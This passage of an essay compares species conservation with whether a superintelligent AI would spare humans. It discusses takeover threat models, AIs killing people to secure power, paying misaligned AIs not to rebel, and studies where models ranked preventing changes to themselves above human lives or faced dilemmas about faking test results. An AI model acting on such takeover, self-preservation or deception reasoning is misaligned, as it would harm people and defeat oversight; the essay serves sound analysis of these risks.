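### "Call up Colossal"

If a species can be recreated after extinction, a protector may see less reason to keep the living animals. On April 7, 2025, Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, extinct for some 10,000 years. The animals were gray wolves with a small number of edited genes. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) describes the result as a "genetic proxy" of a dire wolf.

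US interior secretary Doug Burgum complained that 97 percent of species added to the endangered list remain there, and he blamed a focus on "regulation more than innovation", according to Futurism's *Conservation Consternation*. Two days after the dire wolf announcement, he told his staff that people in anguish about losing a species now had a chance to bring it back. Scientific American's *The Dire Wolf Hoopla Hides the Real Story* quotes him as saying, "Pick your favorite species and call up Colossal."

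De-extinction gave officials another argument for protecting less, which they already wanted to do. Burgum's department sent the White House its proposal to narrow the meaning of "harm" on the same day that Colossal announced its wolves (Salon, 2025), so officials must have been working on the proposal before then.

The argument is still dangerous because it weakens Krutilla and Fisher's case for waiting. An owner who thinks she can order new newts sees less reason to wait before draining the pond, even if she is wrong about the newts she can order.

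In June 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) announced an agreement with Colossal to store frozen tissue and cells. Zimmer and Einhorn (2026) report that the company hopes to hold samples of every species protected under the Endangered Species Act, more than 2,300 listings worldwide. Either side can end the agreement, and Colossal would keep whatever it had collected at its own expense. Its executives say they mean to add to habitat protection, not replace it.

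Biologists have used frozen cells from the San Diego zoo's collection to clone black-footed ferrets and add to the species' genetic variety. But a freezer full of condor cells would not preserve what old condors teach young ones, or help any condor that was alive when the cells were taken.

### The statue and the better statue

Most people feel that something has gone wrong if a protector lets the animals die and makes new ones, even if the new ones are just as good. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to explain why in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which defends a bias in favor of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when someone could replace them with more valuable ones.

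Cohen's example is a fine statue whose owner destroys it to make a slightly better one. She ends up with more beauty than before, but Cohen thinks that if she does this happily, she has mistreated the first statue by treating it as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value" (quoted by Nebel (2021) in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*). She cared about the beauty but didn't mind which statue had it. Someone who valued the statue itself would have a reason to regret losing it, whatever she got in exchange.

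Cohen also thought that people can value a thing because of its special relation to them, and that some things should be accepted as they are. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes that he did not think the bias was absolute. A sufficiently better statue might justify losing the existing one.

The owner of Clark's whales would fail Cohen's test even after we gave her an existence value, because her formula depends only on how many whales there are. If she could sell all 1,180 and restock the sea with 1,180 new ones for less than she earned from the sale, she would do it. The result is much worse when applied to people. Nebel points out that classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, must accept that it can be right to end one worthwhile life to create another.

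The distinction also suggests a different reading of the condor dispute. Activists who preferred extinction to captivity seem to have cared more about the wildness that condors stood for than about the last condors. Snyder said, "We had to prove the condor was a bird," and complained that managing a symbol was like managing smoke rings.

Nebel agrees that we shouldn't care about a valuable thing only for the value in it, but he doubts that this is enough to justify keeping it. Suppose you lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana in acquiring another of her dresses that is just as valuable in the same way. It isn't obvious that you have much to regret. Pleasure is good for its own sake, but nobody has a reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a nicer one could replace it.

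Other philosophers have looked for the missing reason in different places, and an AI would not be equally bound by all of them.

- Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that many of Cohen's cases can be explained by counting a thing's history as part of its value. The original statue then scores higher than it seemed to. But an AI could still replace it once the improvement was large enough.
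- Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people become attached to the things in their lives and that breaking an attachment hurts. This gives an AI a reason not to take away someone's family. It gives less reason not to replace everyone at once, since nobody would be left to grieve.
- Nebel's own proposal is that we should keep things whose existence can go well or badly *for them*, out of concern for their good. A happier replacement does nothing for the person it replaces.

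Nebel's version gives people the most protection. It may give a species as such very little, because it is unclear whether anything can be good for a species apart from being good for its members. An AI that cared about humans in this way would protect the people who exist, and humanity would survive as a result.

### Parasites with better manners

Even if an AI wants to keep existing humans, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect its other preferences to interfere, as they explain on the If Anyone Builds It site. They argue from what people would do to nature if they could. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. Given the technology, few people would leave this unchanged. Many would at least give the larvae an anesthetic to numb the animals, or alter the flies to lay their eggs in plants. An AI that found some human states of mind as ugly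 as we find screwworms might keep a breed of people with music or loneliness edited out.

People already treat the screwworm fly differently from a panda. The United States got rid of its screwworms decades ago by releasing sterilized males, and few conservationists complained.

People would edit the screwworm mainly to protect cows, though, so the comparison doesn't show that they would remake a harmless animal to suit their taste. Dog breeds are better evidence for that. Editing one species to protect another may be more worrying than the point Yudkowsky and Soares make. Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, so an AI that cared about all sentient life, as Sutskever hopes, could want to edit people to protect those animals, just as people want to edit screwworms to protect cows.

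Another danger is that the agent might replace the individuals alive today. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines an AI that loves a special kind of symmetry found in human bodies. The people alive today wouldn't be the most symmetrical ones possible, so the AI could clone the best specimen or engineer improved ones. It could also keep them in something like a farm to fit in more of them. Farmers bred and kept chickens this way for eggs and meat, and some modern chickens grow such large breasts that they can't walk.

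This is Cohen's point about the statue, with people as the vessels. It is a strong objection to Musk's hope that an AI will spare humans because they are interesting, since an AI could probably make something more interesting, or keep only a record. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that an AI with a taste for history might preserve human brains "in amber" or save a file of how people's atoms were arranged. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI that specifically cared about people's welfare would be a different case.

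Yudkowsky and Soares think most ways of caring would still go wrong. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It), they imagine an AI that sets aside a tiny part of the universe for "free people getting what they want", and list ways it could interpret this. It might grant every wish, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might keep people apart for their own safety. It might hold them forever to the values of the 2020s, or let them change but nudge them toward what it preferred. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

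### Would the helper ask?

Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued about this online in 2023. Christiano thought that people care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, and that an AI might too. For example, he thought people care a little about real cows getting what they want, and try not to do things to them that the cows would find perverse if they understood. He distinguished this from enjoying having cows around, a taste that some well-designed cow-shaped objects might satisfy better.

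Soares proposed the word "pseudokindness" for using some resources to satisfy the preferences of whatever weaker agents exist, because he thought "kindness" suggested too much. An AI could be pseudokind and still badly harm people. If it granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would end up alive and well. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

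Soares also doubted that humans are pseudokind. Suppose we met a young alien civilization and could fulfill its desires, leave it alone, or teach it the meaning of friendship. He guessed that we would teach it friendship, which would help the aliens become more like us whether or not they had asked.

Christiano replied that ordinary kindness doesn't work this way. If people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate it, people try something else. A few utilitarians might "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was peculiar to utilitarians. Most people would ask the creatures first, learn that they didn't want this kind of help, and not impose it on them.

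Christiano asked Soares to picture aliens waiting for humans to arrive. One alien says that humans gain nothing from killing them and seem to care a little, so humans may leave them alone with a scrap of the universe. Another is sure that humans will have strong opinions about alien society and will transform it into something as bad as death. Christiano found the first alien more believable. He said that respecting someone's preferences usually involves respecting their independence, and that a helper can avoid killing everyone without a perfect theory of what they would want if they were wiser. He therefore thought it misleading to call the right kind of caring a tiny target.

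Soares answered that he was mainly imagining not help that people would hate, but people with inconsistent wishes who agree to each change as it comes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He said that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and that some would commit to them permanently if they could. Another participant replied that a helper worried about this could simply leave the aliens alone.

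The exchange moved Soares somewhat toward thinking that an unaligned AI might keep existing humans around and "warp them in some direction it prefers" instead of killing them. He also thought it might confine people and give them power before they had the wisdom to use it. Christiano accepted that an AI could plausibly care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want. He denied only that it would probably be indifferent.

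Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, expected that if he thought about kindness for long enough, he would stop favoring beings who are alive now over those who could exist instead. An AI that came to the same view would be kind and still replace us. Christiano answered that such impartiality is common among utilitarians but rare among everyone else. They were discussing the same question Cohen asked about the statue, though neither mentioned him.

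Christiano seems right about the crudest cases. An agent that cares what people want and can ask them would presumably learn that they don't want to die. But history gives less support to the idea that helpers stop when the people they are helping object. From the nineteenth century until well into the twentieth, the US government took Native American children from their families and sent them to boarding schools that tried to replace their languages and customs. Many officials believed they were helping the children. Parents objected from the beginning, but the policy lasted for generations.

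Those officials had other motives, including land, so they are an imperfect example of kindness. But they show that helpers can hear an objection and attribute it to the problem they want to fix. If an AI thought loneliness was a defect and a lonely person asked to be left as she is, it might likewise attribute her request to her loneliness.

### By their own lights

An AI could ask people what kind of protection they want, which was impossible with the condors when the choice was between safety in a zoo and freedom with probable poisoning. People's answers would rule out many of the outcomes that the AI might otherwise count as success.

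Records, frozen cells and improved replacements would not protect anyone alive today. Digital copies of people's brains are a harder case, because some people would regard the copy as themselves. Soares says that most people he meets doubt this, and if an AI copied everyone and then destroyed their bodies, it would have killed everyone whose doubts were correct. Keeping a small breeding population would protect only its members. If the AI kept 10,000 of eight billion people, humanity would survive, but 99.9999 percent of people would die.

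Whether confinement counts as protection depends more on its terms. People who had the Earth to themselves and ran their own affairs might well call that protection, even if an AI controlled everything beyond it. Yudkowsky and Soares would call it a tragedy, because of all that people could have done with the rest of the universe, but it is much closer than a cage to what most people mean by being safe. Terms that would be intolerable if permanent could also be acceptable in a temporary rescue, as captivity was to the condors' defenders.

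If an AI edits people's minds, a lot depends on when it asks for their consent. People already take drugs that change their moods, and someone who asked an AI to cure her depression would have no complaint if it worked. But if the AI removed her loneliness first and asked her afterwards, her approval wouldn't be evidence that the change protected her, because the AI could have edited in the approval too. Only she can judge whether a change protects her, and she has to do so before it is made, knowing where later changes will lead. Asking her then addresses Soares's worry about people who agree to one step at a time, but only if the AI is honest about all the steps.

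People would also give different answers. The Chumash activists and the biologists both had a stake in the condor, and no single decision could have satisfied both groups. If an AI asked humanity whether to abolish aging or loneliness and then imposed the majority's choice on everyone, it would have consulted the beneficiaries, as Christiano expects, but still forced the change on perhaps billions of people who didn't want it. To protect people by their own standards, it would have to let each person refuse.

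## How small a concern could keep humans alive

An AI that let each person refuse its help would have to give up some resources to leave room for those who refused. Keeping the newts' pond cost $300 a year in wheat. Several writers on AI have tried to estimate how much an AI would give up by sparing humans, and all their estimates are tiny fractions of what a very powerful AI could own.

### What sparing humans would cost

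Keeping humans alive would require an AI to give up some resources, and the lost sunlight is the easiest to calculate. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, leaving Earth dark and frozen. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap in the collectors and give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, the fraction that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky gives this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He compares asking the AI for this light to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion.

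People could survive on even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. In practice they would need much more sunlight than that, because crops turn very little of it into food.

One planet's sunlight would hardly matter to an AI that could also send machines to other stars. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) argues that keeping people alive would then mainly delay the AI. If it expanded its industry as fast as it could, it might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. To avoid killing people, it would have to slow down, perhaps while it built shelters and moved them in. Greenblatt guesses that this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it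 could eventually reach.

Astronomy supports this estimate. The expansion of space is accelerating, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing leaving Earth today can ever reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year that limit shrinks by about one light-year, and about three more galaxies pass beyond it. Shortening a sphere's radius by one part in 16.5 billion reduces its volume by about one part in 5.5 billion. A one-month delay would therefore shrink the reachable volume by about one part in 66 billion, and a delay of five and a half years would shrink it by about one part in a billion.

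These figures depend on the AI travelling at almost the speed of light and having no competitors. If other civilizations were about a billion light-years apart, and each kept whatever it reached first, a year's delay would reduce what the AI could reach by about one part in 300 million. Ord warns that his limits depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. Most cosmologists expect this, but it is not settled.

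Christiano gave a similar range when he argued with Soares in 2023. He thought an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans.

| What the AI does for humans | Rough cost as a share of its resources |
|---|---|
| Leaves a gap for sunlight, if it owns only the solar system | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Waits a year before expanding to other galaxies | 1 in 5.5 billion |
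| Waits a month | 1 in 66 billion |
| Preserves Earth's environment | Probably less than 1 in a billion |
| Keeps people only as digital copies | About 1 in a trillion |

Many people would regard the way of keeping humans alive that uses the fewest resources as death. Greenblatt points out that an AI with very little concern for humans might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter.

### Why a low price is not enough

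Yudkowsky used his sunlight figure to answer people who thought that AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He replied that owners don't give things away just because the loss would be small. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but he would have to want to. Even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could buy.

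If an AI wanted people to live, it would not need a large solar system to support them, since 800 gigawatts is a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone.

Greenblatt and Christiano accept that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them. They disagree with Yudkowsky about how likely an AI is to have a small reason to keep them alive. Christiano argues from the example of humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. He thinks humans would give more than a millionth of their resources to protect the interests of weaker creatures, and he finds it hard to see why an AI should be a million times less kind.

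The spending figures roughly support his claim about humans. A millionth of the world's income is a little over $100 million a year. Governments spend several hundred times as much, $82 billion a year, on biodiversity and landscapes at home, though not all of it is for the animals' sake. Guenard and colleagues found $77 million a year for projects aimed at species, which is slightly less than a millionth of the world's income but about 700 times a billionth.

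Whether an AI would resemble humans in this way is much less certain. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that people's habit of caring a little about almost everything may be a quirk from peer pressure and a tribal past. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that an AI that picked up such a concern would probably lose it as it reflected on its goals and modified itself. One example can't settle this, and the rest of the calculation assumes the AI has some concern.

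Humans may care about other species by more than a millionth, yet many species are in trouble because protecting them takes much more than a millionth of what people own. People and orangutans live on the same planet, so leaving the orangutans a forest uses up a noticeable part of what people own. An AI with billions of galaxies would find it far easier to be generous. This is probably the best reason to think that the prospects for humans are better than the human record suggests.

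At first, though, the AI would have little more than Earth, not billions of galaxies. A millionth of Earth's land is about 150 square kilometers, slightly less than Liechtenstein. To spare everyone at that stage, the AI would have to count its future resources as part of its budget, like a student who borrows against a future salary.

### A share or a fixed amount

An AI has share-type concern for humans if it gives up a fixed fraction of its resources for them, however rich it becomes. If that fraction is a millionth and sparing humans takes a billionth, the AI gives up a thousand times what is needed. This remains true if the AI turns out to own a hundred times as many galaxies, as long as sparing humans still takes a billionth of the total.

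An AI could instead have a fixed-value concern, meaning that human survival is worth a set amount to it and a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh it. A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, on the website of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives the example of an AI that counts each human death as −1 and each star it can use as +1,000. To that AI, eight billion deaths are as bad as losing eight million stars.

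The reader thought this AI would spare humans, because eight billion lives are worth much more to it than the solar system and much less than the whole reachable universe. (The reader also thought there was only about a 1 percent chance of an AI sparing humans for a reason like this.) But the AI has to compare the deaths with what it would lose by preventing them. Our galaxy contains about a hundred billion stars, 12,500 times the eight million that the AI would give up to save everyone. At Ord's rate, it loses one galaxy by waiting four months, so it would let everyone die if saving them took that long. On average, it would lose eight million stars in about 14 minutes.

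To accept a delay of one month, the AI would have to value each person at more than three stars. The Sun alone gives off enough energy to run almost four trillion trillion beings that use 100 watts each. An AI that cared equally about everyone who could ever exist would therefore lose far more by waiting than by letting eight billion people die. Humans would be a far smaller minority among the beings it could create than among Patel's trillions of AIs.

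### How much the last galaxy matters

The two forms of concern differ in how much the AI minds losing a small part of its resources. Let W be the AI's resources, c the fraction it would have to give up to spare humans, and h the value it places on human survival. It spares humans if h is larger than the satisfaction it loses by giving up cW.

| The AI's satisfaction from its own resources | What it loses by sparing humans | When it spares them |
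|---|---|---|
| W (twice as much is twice as good) | cW | Only while W is less than h ÷ c |
| ln W (each doubling adds the same amount) | About c | Whenever h is more than about c, however rich it is |
| 1 − e^(−αW) (satisfaction has a ceiling) | An amount that shrinks toward zero as W grows | Always, once it is rich enough |

In the first row, no amount of concern keeps humans alive once the AI is rich enough. The second row is share-type concern, because the AI will give up at most a fixed fraction of its resources. In the third row, the AI's concern has a fixed value but still keeps humans alive, because no gain elsewhere is large enough to outweigh it.

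*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, recommends trying to train AIs to be like the one in the third row. Its main example sets α at 0.01 and measures W in dollars. This AI would rather have a 51 percent chance of $394 than a 50 percent chance of ruling the universe. $394 gives it 98 percent of the satisfaction it could get from any amount of wealth, so the rest of the universe is worth less than 0.02 on its scale. If it valued human survival at 0.02, it would not give up human survival for every galaxy within reach.

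The proposal aims to let companies pay AIs with bad goals as little as ten cents a day not to rebel, and an AI could accept such a salary without caring about anyone. The payments also work only if the AI thinks it is more likely to get paid than to win a rebellion, so they would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win.

A ceiling on satisfaction also wouldn't stop the AI from killing people to protect the little it wants. If killing everyone made it 3 percentage points more likely to keep its $394, it would gain about 0.03, more than the 0.02 it would lose.

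### Which form is more natural

Greenblatt's estimates depend on the AI having something like share-type concern, and a reader of his essay accused him of a fallacy here. Even if saving Earth takes only one galaxy in a billion, the reader argued, the AI could use that galaxy's hundred billion stars for something else. The reader compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1 percent of her money on apples. On this view, small concerns do nothing by default, and an AI would need some extra feature, such as a taste for variety, to make them matter.

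Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, which he thought was a natural way for an agent to care. He said he was not assuming a taste for variety or diminishing returns. He called the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference. The reader thought Greenblatt's description of slight caring fitted humans, and groups that bargain over a budget, better than AIs trained by trial and error to earn rewards.

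Another reader compared the idea to scope insensitivity and thought it "absolutely bonkers" to expect that of a superintelligence. The comparison is useful because it shows that insensitivity to numbers, which was bad for the birds in the survey, could be good for humans. An AI that valued owning a billion galaxies and a billion minus one equally would be safer for humans, since it would hardly notice giving up the resources they need. Humans would be best off if the AI were insensitive to the number of galaxies but sensitive to the number of people, and nobody has explained why it would be both.

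Humans don't fit either form exactly. Conte and colleagues found that willingness to pay rises about half as fast as income. If that held at any scale, an AI a million times richer than humanity would give roughly a thousand times as much, and its share would fall from a millionth to a billionth. Their higher estimate, for critically endangered species, would make the share rise. Both are wild extrapolations from household surveys, but they show that Christiano's one-millionth share might change as wealth grows.

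Greenblatt has another answer, which doesn't depend on how the AI values galaxies. People often care about more than how matter ends up arranged. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their land when leaving them alone required giving up so little. An AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favor people just because they were already using some of it.

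A motive of this kind works like the law against harming newts. The AI would never weigh people against galaxies, so the reader's arithmetic about stars would be irrelevant.

### How even a steady share can fail

Share-type concern is enough to spare humans only if the AI loses very little by sparing them. Impatience alone could make that loss much larger. If the AI discounts the future at a yearly rate r, delaying all its plans by a month reduces their value by a fraction of about r ÷ 12.

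| Discount rate | Cost of a month's delay to the AI |
|---|---|
| 0.0012% a year | 1 in a million |
| 1% a year | 1 in 1,200 |
| 6% a year | 1 in 200 |

The last rate led the owner in the whale example to kill all her whales. But even a rate that a human investor would round down to zero would outweigh the concern of an AI that gives a millionth. Greenblatt lists impatience as one of the main ways a small concern could fail. He adds that impatient AIs are less likely to seize power, because much of the reward lies in the distant future, and more likely to accept a deal with humans.

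Competition could also make an AI give up more to save people. Suppose that two equally large AIs will eventually divide the galaxies in proportion to their size, and that each doubles its industry every month. If one stops growing for a month to move people into shelters and the other doesn't, the first ends up with a third of the galaxies instead of half. It loses a third of what it would otherwise have had, instead of a billionth.

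If both AIs stopped, neither would fall behind the other, but they would have the same free-rider problem as the fifty neighbors around the pond. AIs that could make binding agreements might avoid this. In 2023 Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because a few days' head start could give one side a much larger share.

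An AI might also never get around to helping. Most people would give a cent to save an obscure beetle, but hardly anyone would take ten minutes to find out where to send the money. Greenblatt says people and organizations almost never do well at pursuing tiny goals that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks an AI that was reorganizing the whole planet would be better placed to pursue such goals, and he considers this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

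The reader who brought up apples suggested a related problem. Suppose an AI chooses partly at random but favors the options it prefers. If saving Earth took a single decision, the AI might make it. But if saving Earth takes ten steps, and at each step the AI has a 50 percent chance of switching to something it wants more, it has about a one in a thousand chance of finishing. So a sincere answer to "Would you save the humans?" could be a poor guide to what the AI would do.

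Finally, the AI might kill people in order to win. If killing most of humanity raised its chance of taking over from 98 to 99 percent, the killing would be worth about 1 percent of everything it hoped to gain. A concern for humans worth only a millionth of that total would not come close to stopping it. Greenblatt thinks only a concern that ranked among the AI's main goals could greatly reduce such deaths. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

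This danger is greatest with weaker AIs, which have more to fear from human resistance. Christiano thought even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI might also kill fewer people to keep human allies for a while.

### What the guesses add up to

Greenblatt tried to quantify this. He defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He counts people as dead if the AI alters them beyond recognition without their informed consent, or replaces them with digital copies they would not have accepted. Extinction means the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years.

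He starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He then gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough, for reasons such as impatience, competition and neglect. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough to keep industrial expansion from killing most people. He raises this slightly because he sees perhaps a 30 percent chance of a motive large enough for the AI to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it, and because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He then adds the other ways that people could die.

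| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| The AI wants to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Together these give about a 25 percent chance of extinction. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. He therefore expects about half of all living people to die if AIs take over (25 percent plus 35 percent of the remaining 75 percent).

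The 85 percent and 20 percent figures are guesses with no data behind them, and Greenblatt calls his essay "low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He also doubts that the exact figures should change what anyone does, since a takeover would be worth avoiding whether it killed a quarter of humanity or nine tenths of it.

The 85 percent also includes motives other than valuing humans for their own sake. An AI might keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who would pay for them, or hoped to strike a bargain with powerful beings elsewhere. In a reply to a reader, he put the chance that an AI would itself be slightly kind, in the sense of valuing humans for their own sake, at roughly 50 percent. If kindness were the only motive counted, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough to keep humans alive would be about 40 percent instead of 70.

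The reader who proposed the example with the stars shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at 10 to 15 percent at most, with aliens and bargains included. With that estimate, the same calculation gives about 10 percent.

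## What current AI models appear to value, and whether it guides what they do

Greenblatt and his reader disagreed widely about how likely an AI is to have some motive to spare humans, and neither had data on what AIs care about. Researchers have begun to collect such data by asking today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to choose between outcomes. In this research, a model "prefers" whatever it tends to choose, whether or not it feels anything.

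People's survey answers don't reliably predict what they would actually pay to protect a species, and a model's answers could predict its actions just as poorly.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The team drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the team asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders.

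To turn the choices into numbers, the team assumed that an outcome's utility to the model varies a little each time, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x 84 percent of the time. The team looked for the means and variances that best matched all the choices. This only makes sense if the choices are fairly consistent, since a model that picked A over B, B over C and C over A would have no ranking to find. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples contained such a cycle.

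The team also asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The model values two groups of people equally when their curves give the same utility. If both countries' curves have the same a, one life in the first country is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

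The ten-to-one ratio may exaggerate how strongly GPT-4o favored Japan. If b differs by 0.23 between two countries, one life in the favored country is worth 1.6 in the other when a is 0.5, but ten when a is 0.1. A model that hardly responds to the number of lives, much as people valued saving 2,000 and 200,000 birds about equally, will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it favors one country only slightly.

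On such a curve, going from eight billion people to four billion loses no more value than going from two people to one. A powerful AI that valued the number of living people in this way would have little reason to keep most of them alive. But the team fitted the curve to survey answers, and nobody has shown that it would describe an AI's decision about how many people to keep alive.

The same study offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate is high for the near future and falls for later periods. The team took this as a sign that the larger models give considerable weight to the long term. But this pattern would not help humans who needed an AI to wait a month before expanding, because a hyperbolic discounter most dislikes delays that start immediately.

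### The same choice in a news article

In the Vancouver survey, the value people put on rescue equipment depended on what the interviewer had asked about first. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, looked for a similar effect in five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each model to choose between outcomes while it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. Each model made 122,500 choices, covering 50 outcomes.

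The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. But 61 percent of outcomes moved significantly between at least one pair of settings, and the rankings of human lives, animals and the AI's own survival were among the least stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The money value of a human life typically varied by a factor of almost two.

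In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to the AI itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings. No single setting obviously reveals what the model "really" values. Trhlik and colleagues argue that the bare question earlier researchers used is just another setting, and often an unusual one.

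### From answers to choices

Several teams have compared the values a model endorses in general with the choices it makes in particular cases. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then gave them hypothetical cases in which they controlled a car that could avoid five pedestrians by hitting one or two others. Across 23 sets of questions like this, the chance that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and the specific cases.

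*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas for AI systems. In one, an AI has faked its test results, and exposing it would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. Each action serves some of 16 values, such as truthfulness or care, so a model's choices produce a ranking of the values. The team also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values mattered more.

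The correlation between each model's stated and revealed rankings of values was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first when choosing. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the rankings are better described as unrelated than as opposed. Another AI model decided which values each action served, which may explain some of the mismatch. The choices still seem informative, because the values they revealed helped predict risky behavior on a separate test.

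People show a similar gap. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, then asked them to choose between responses to real Reddit posts asking for advice. The correlation between the values they reported and the values their choices served was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

The people's choices differed widely from one another, but those of the ten models, five American and five Chinese, were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99. If future AIs are this similar, having several of them in power would do little to protect humans from the preferences of any one.

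### Better work for a better cause

The models in these studies gave up nothing by choosing one outcome over another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for an outcome they preferred. Seven models first ranked outcomes such as saving a thousand people of a given nationality or 60 giant pandas. Each model was then asked for essays, translations, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. Other AI models judged pairs of texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

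| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and no model reliably did better work for its preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. Even the prospect of saving a thousand lives had no detectable effect. The models could have done better, since their work improved when they were urged to try hard. Unlike the models, people who had to pay real money did pay something on average.

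A model might have doubted that the sponsor existed, or tried to write well whatever the prize. Even a person who would give $10 to save an owl might not translate any better to save one. Zhou and Ackerman also note that Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences did predict which charities they recommended and which requests they refused. And the models did worse work for harmful causes, which the researchers had chosen because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. Aversions that developers train on purpose may affect behavior more than preferences that show up only in surveys.

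In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. When the choice was between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models picked the shorter one more often if the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also preferred abstract reflection to the questions people actually ask. These preferences were stronger and more consistent in more capable models, and the researchers doubt that developers intended many of them.

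When choosing between otherwise similar questions, the models picked the one whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear only about 14 percent of the time. None of these results concerns whether people live or die, but this one is relevant to how an AI would treat people it meant to help, because asking them to consent to changes in their lives would often require giving them unwelcome news.

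### People, furniture and profit

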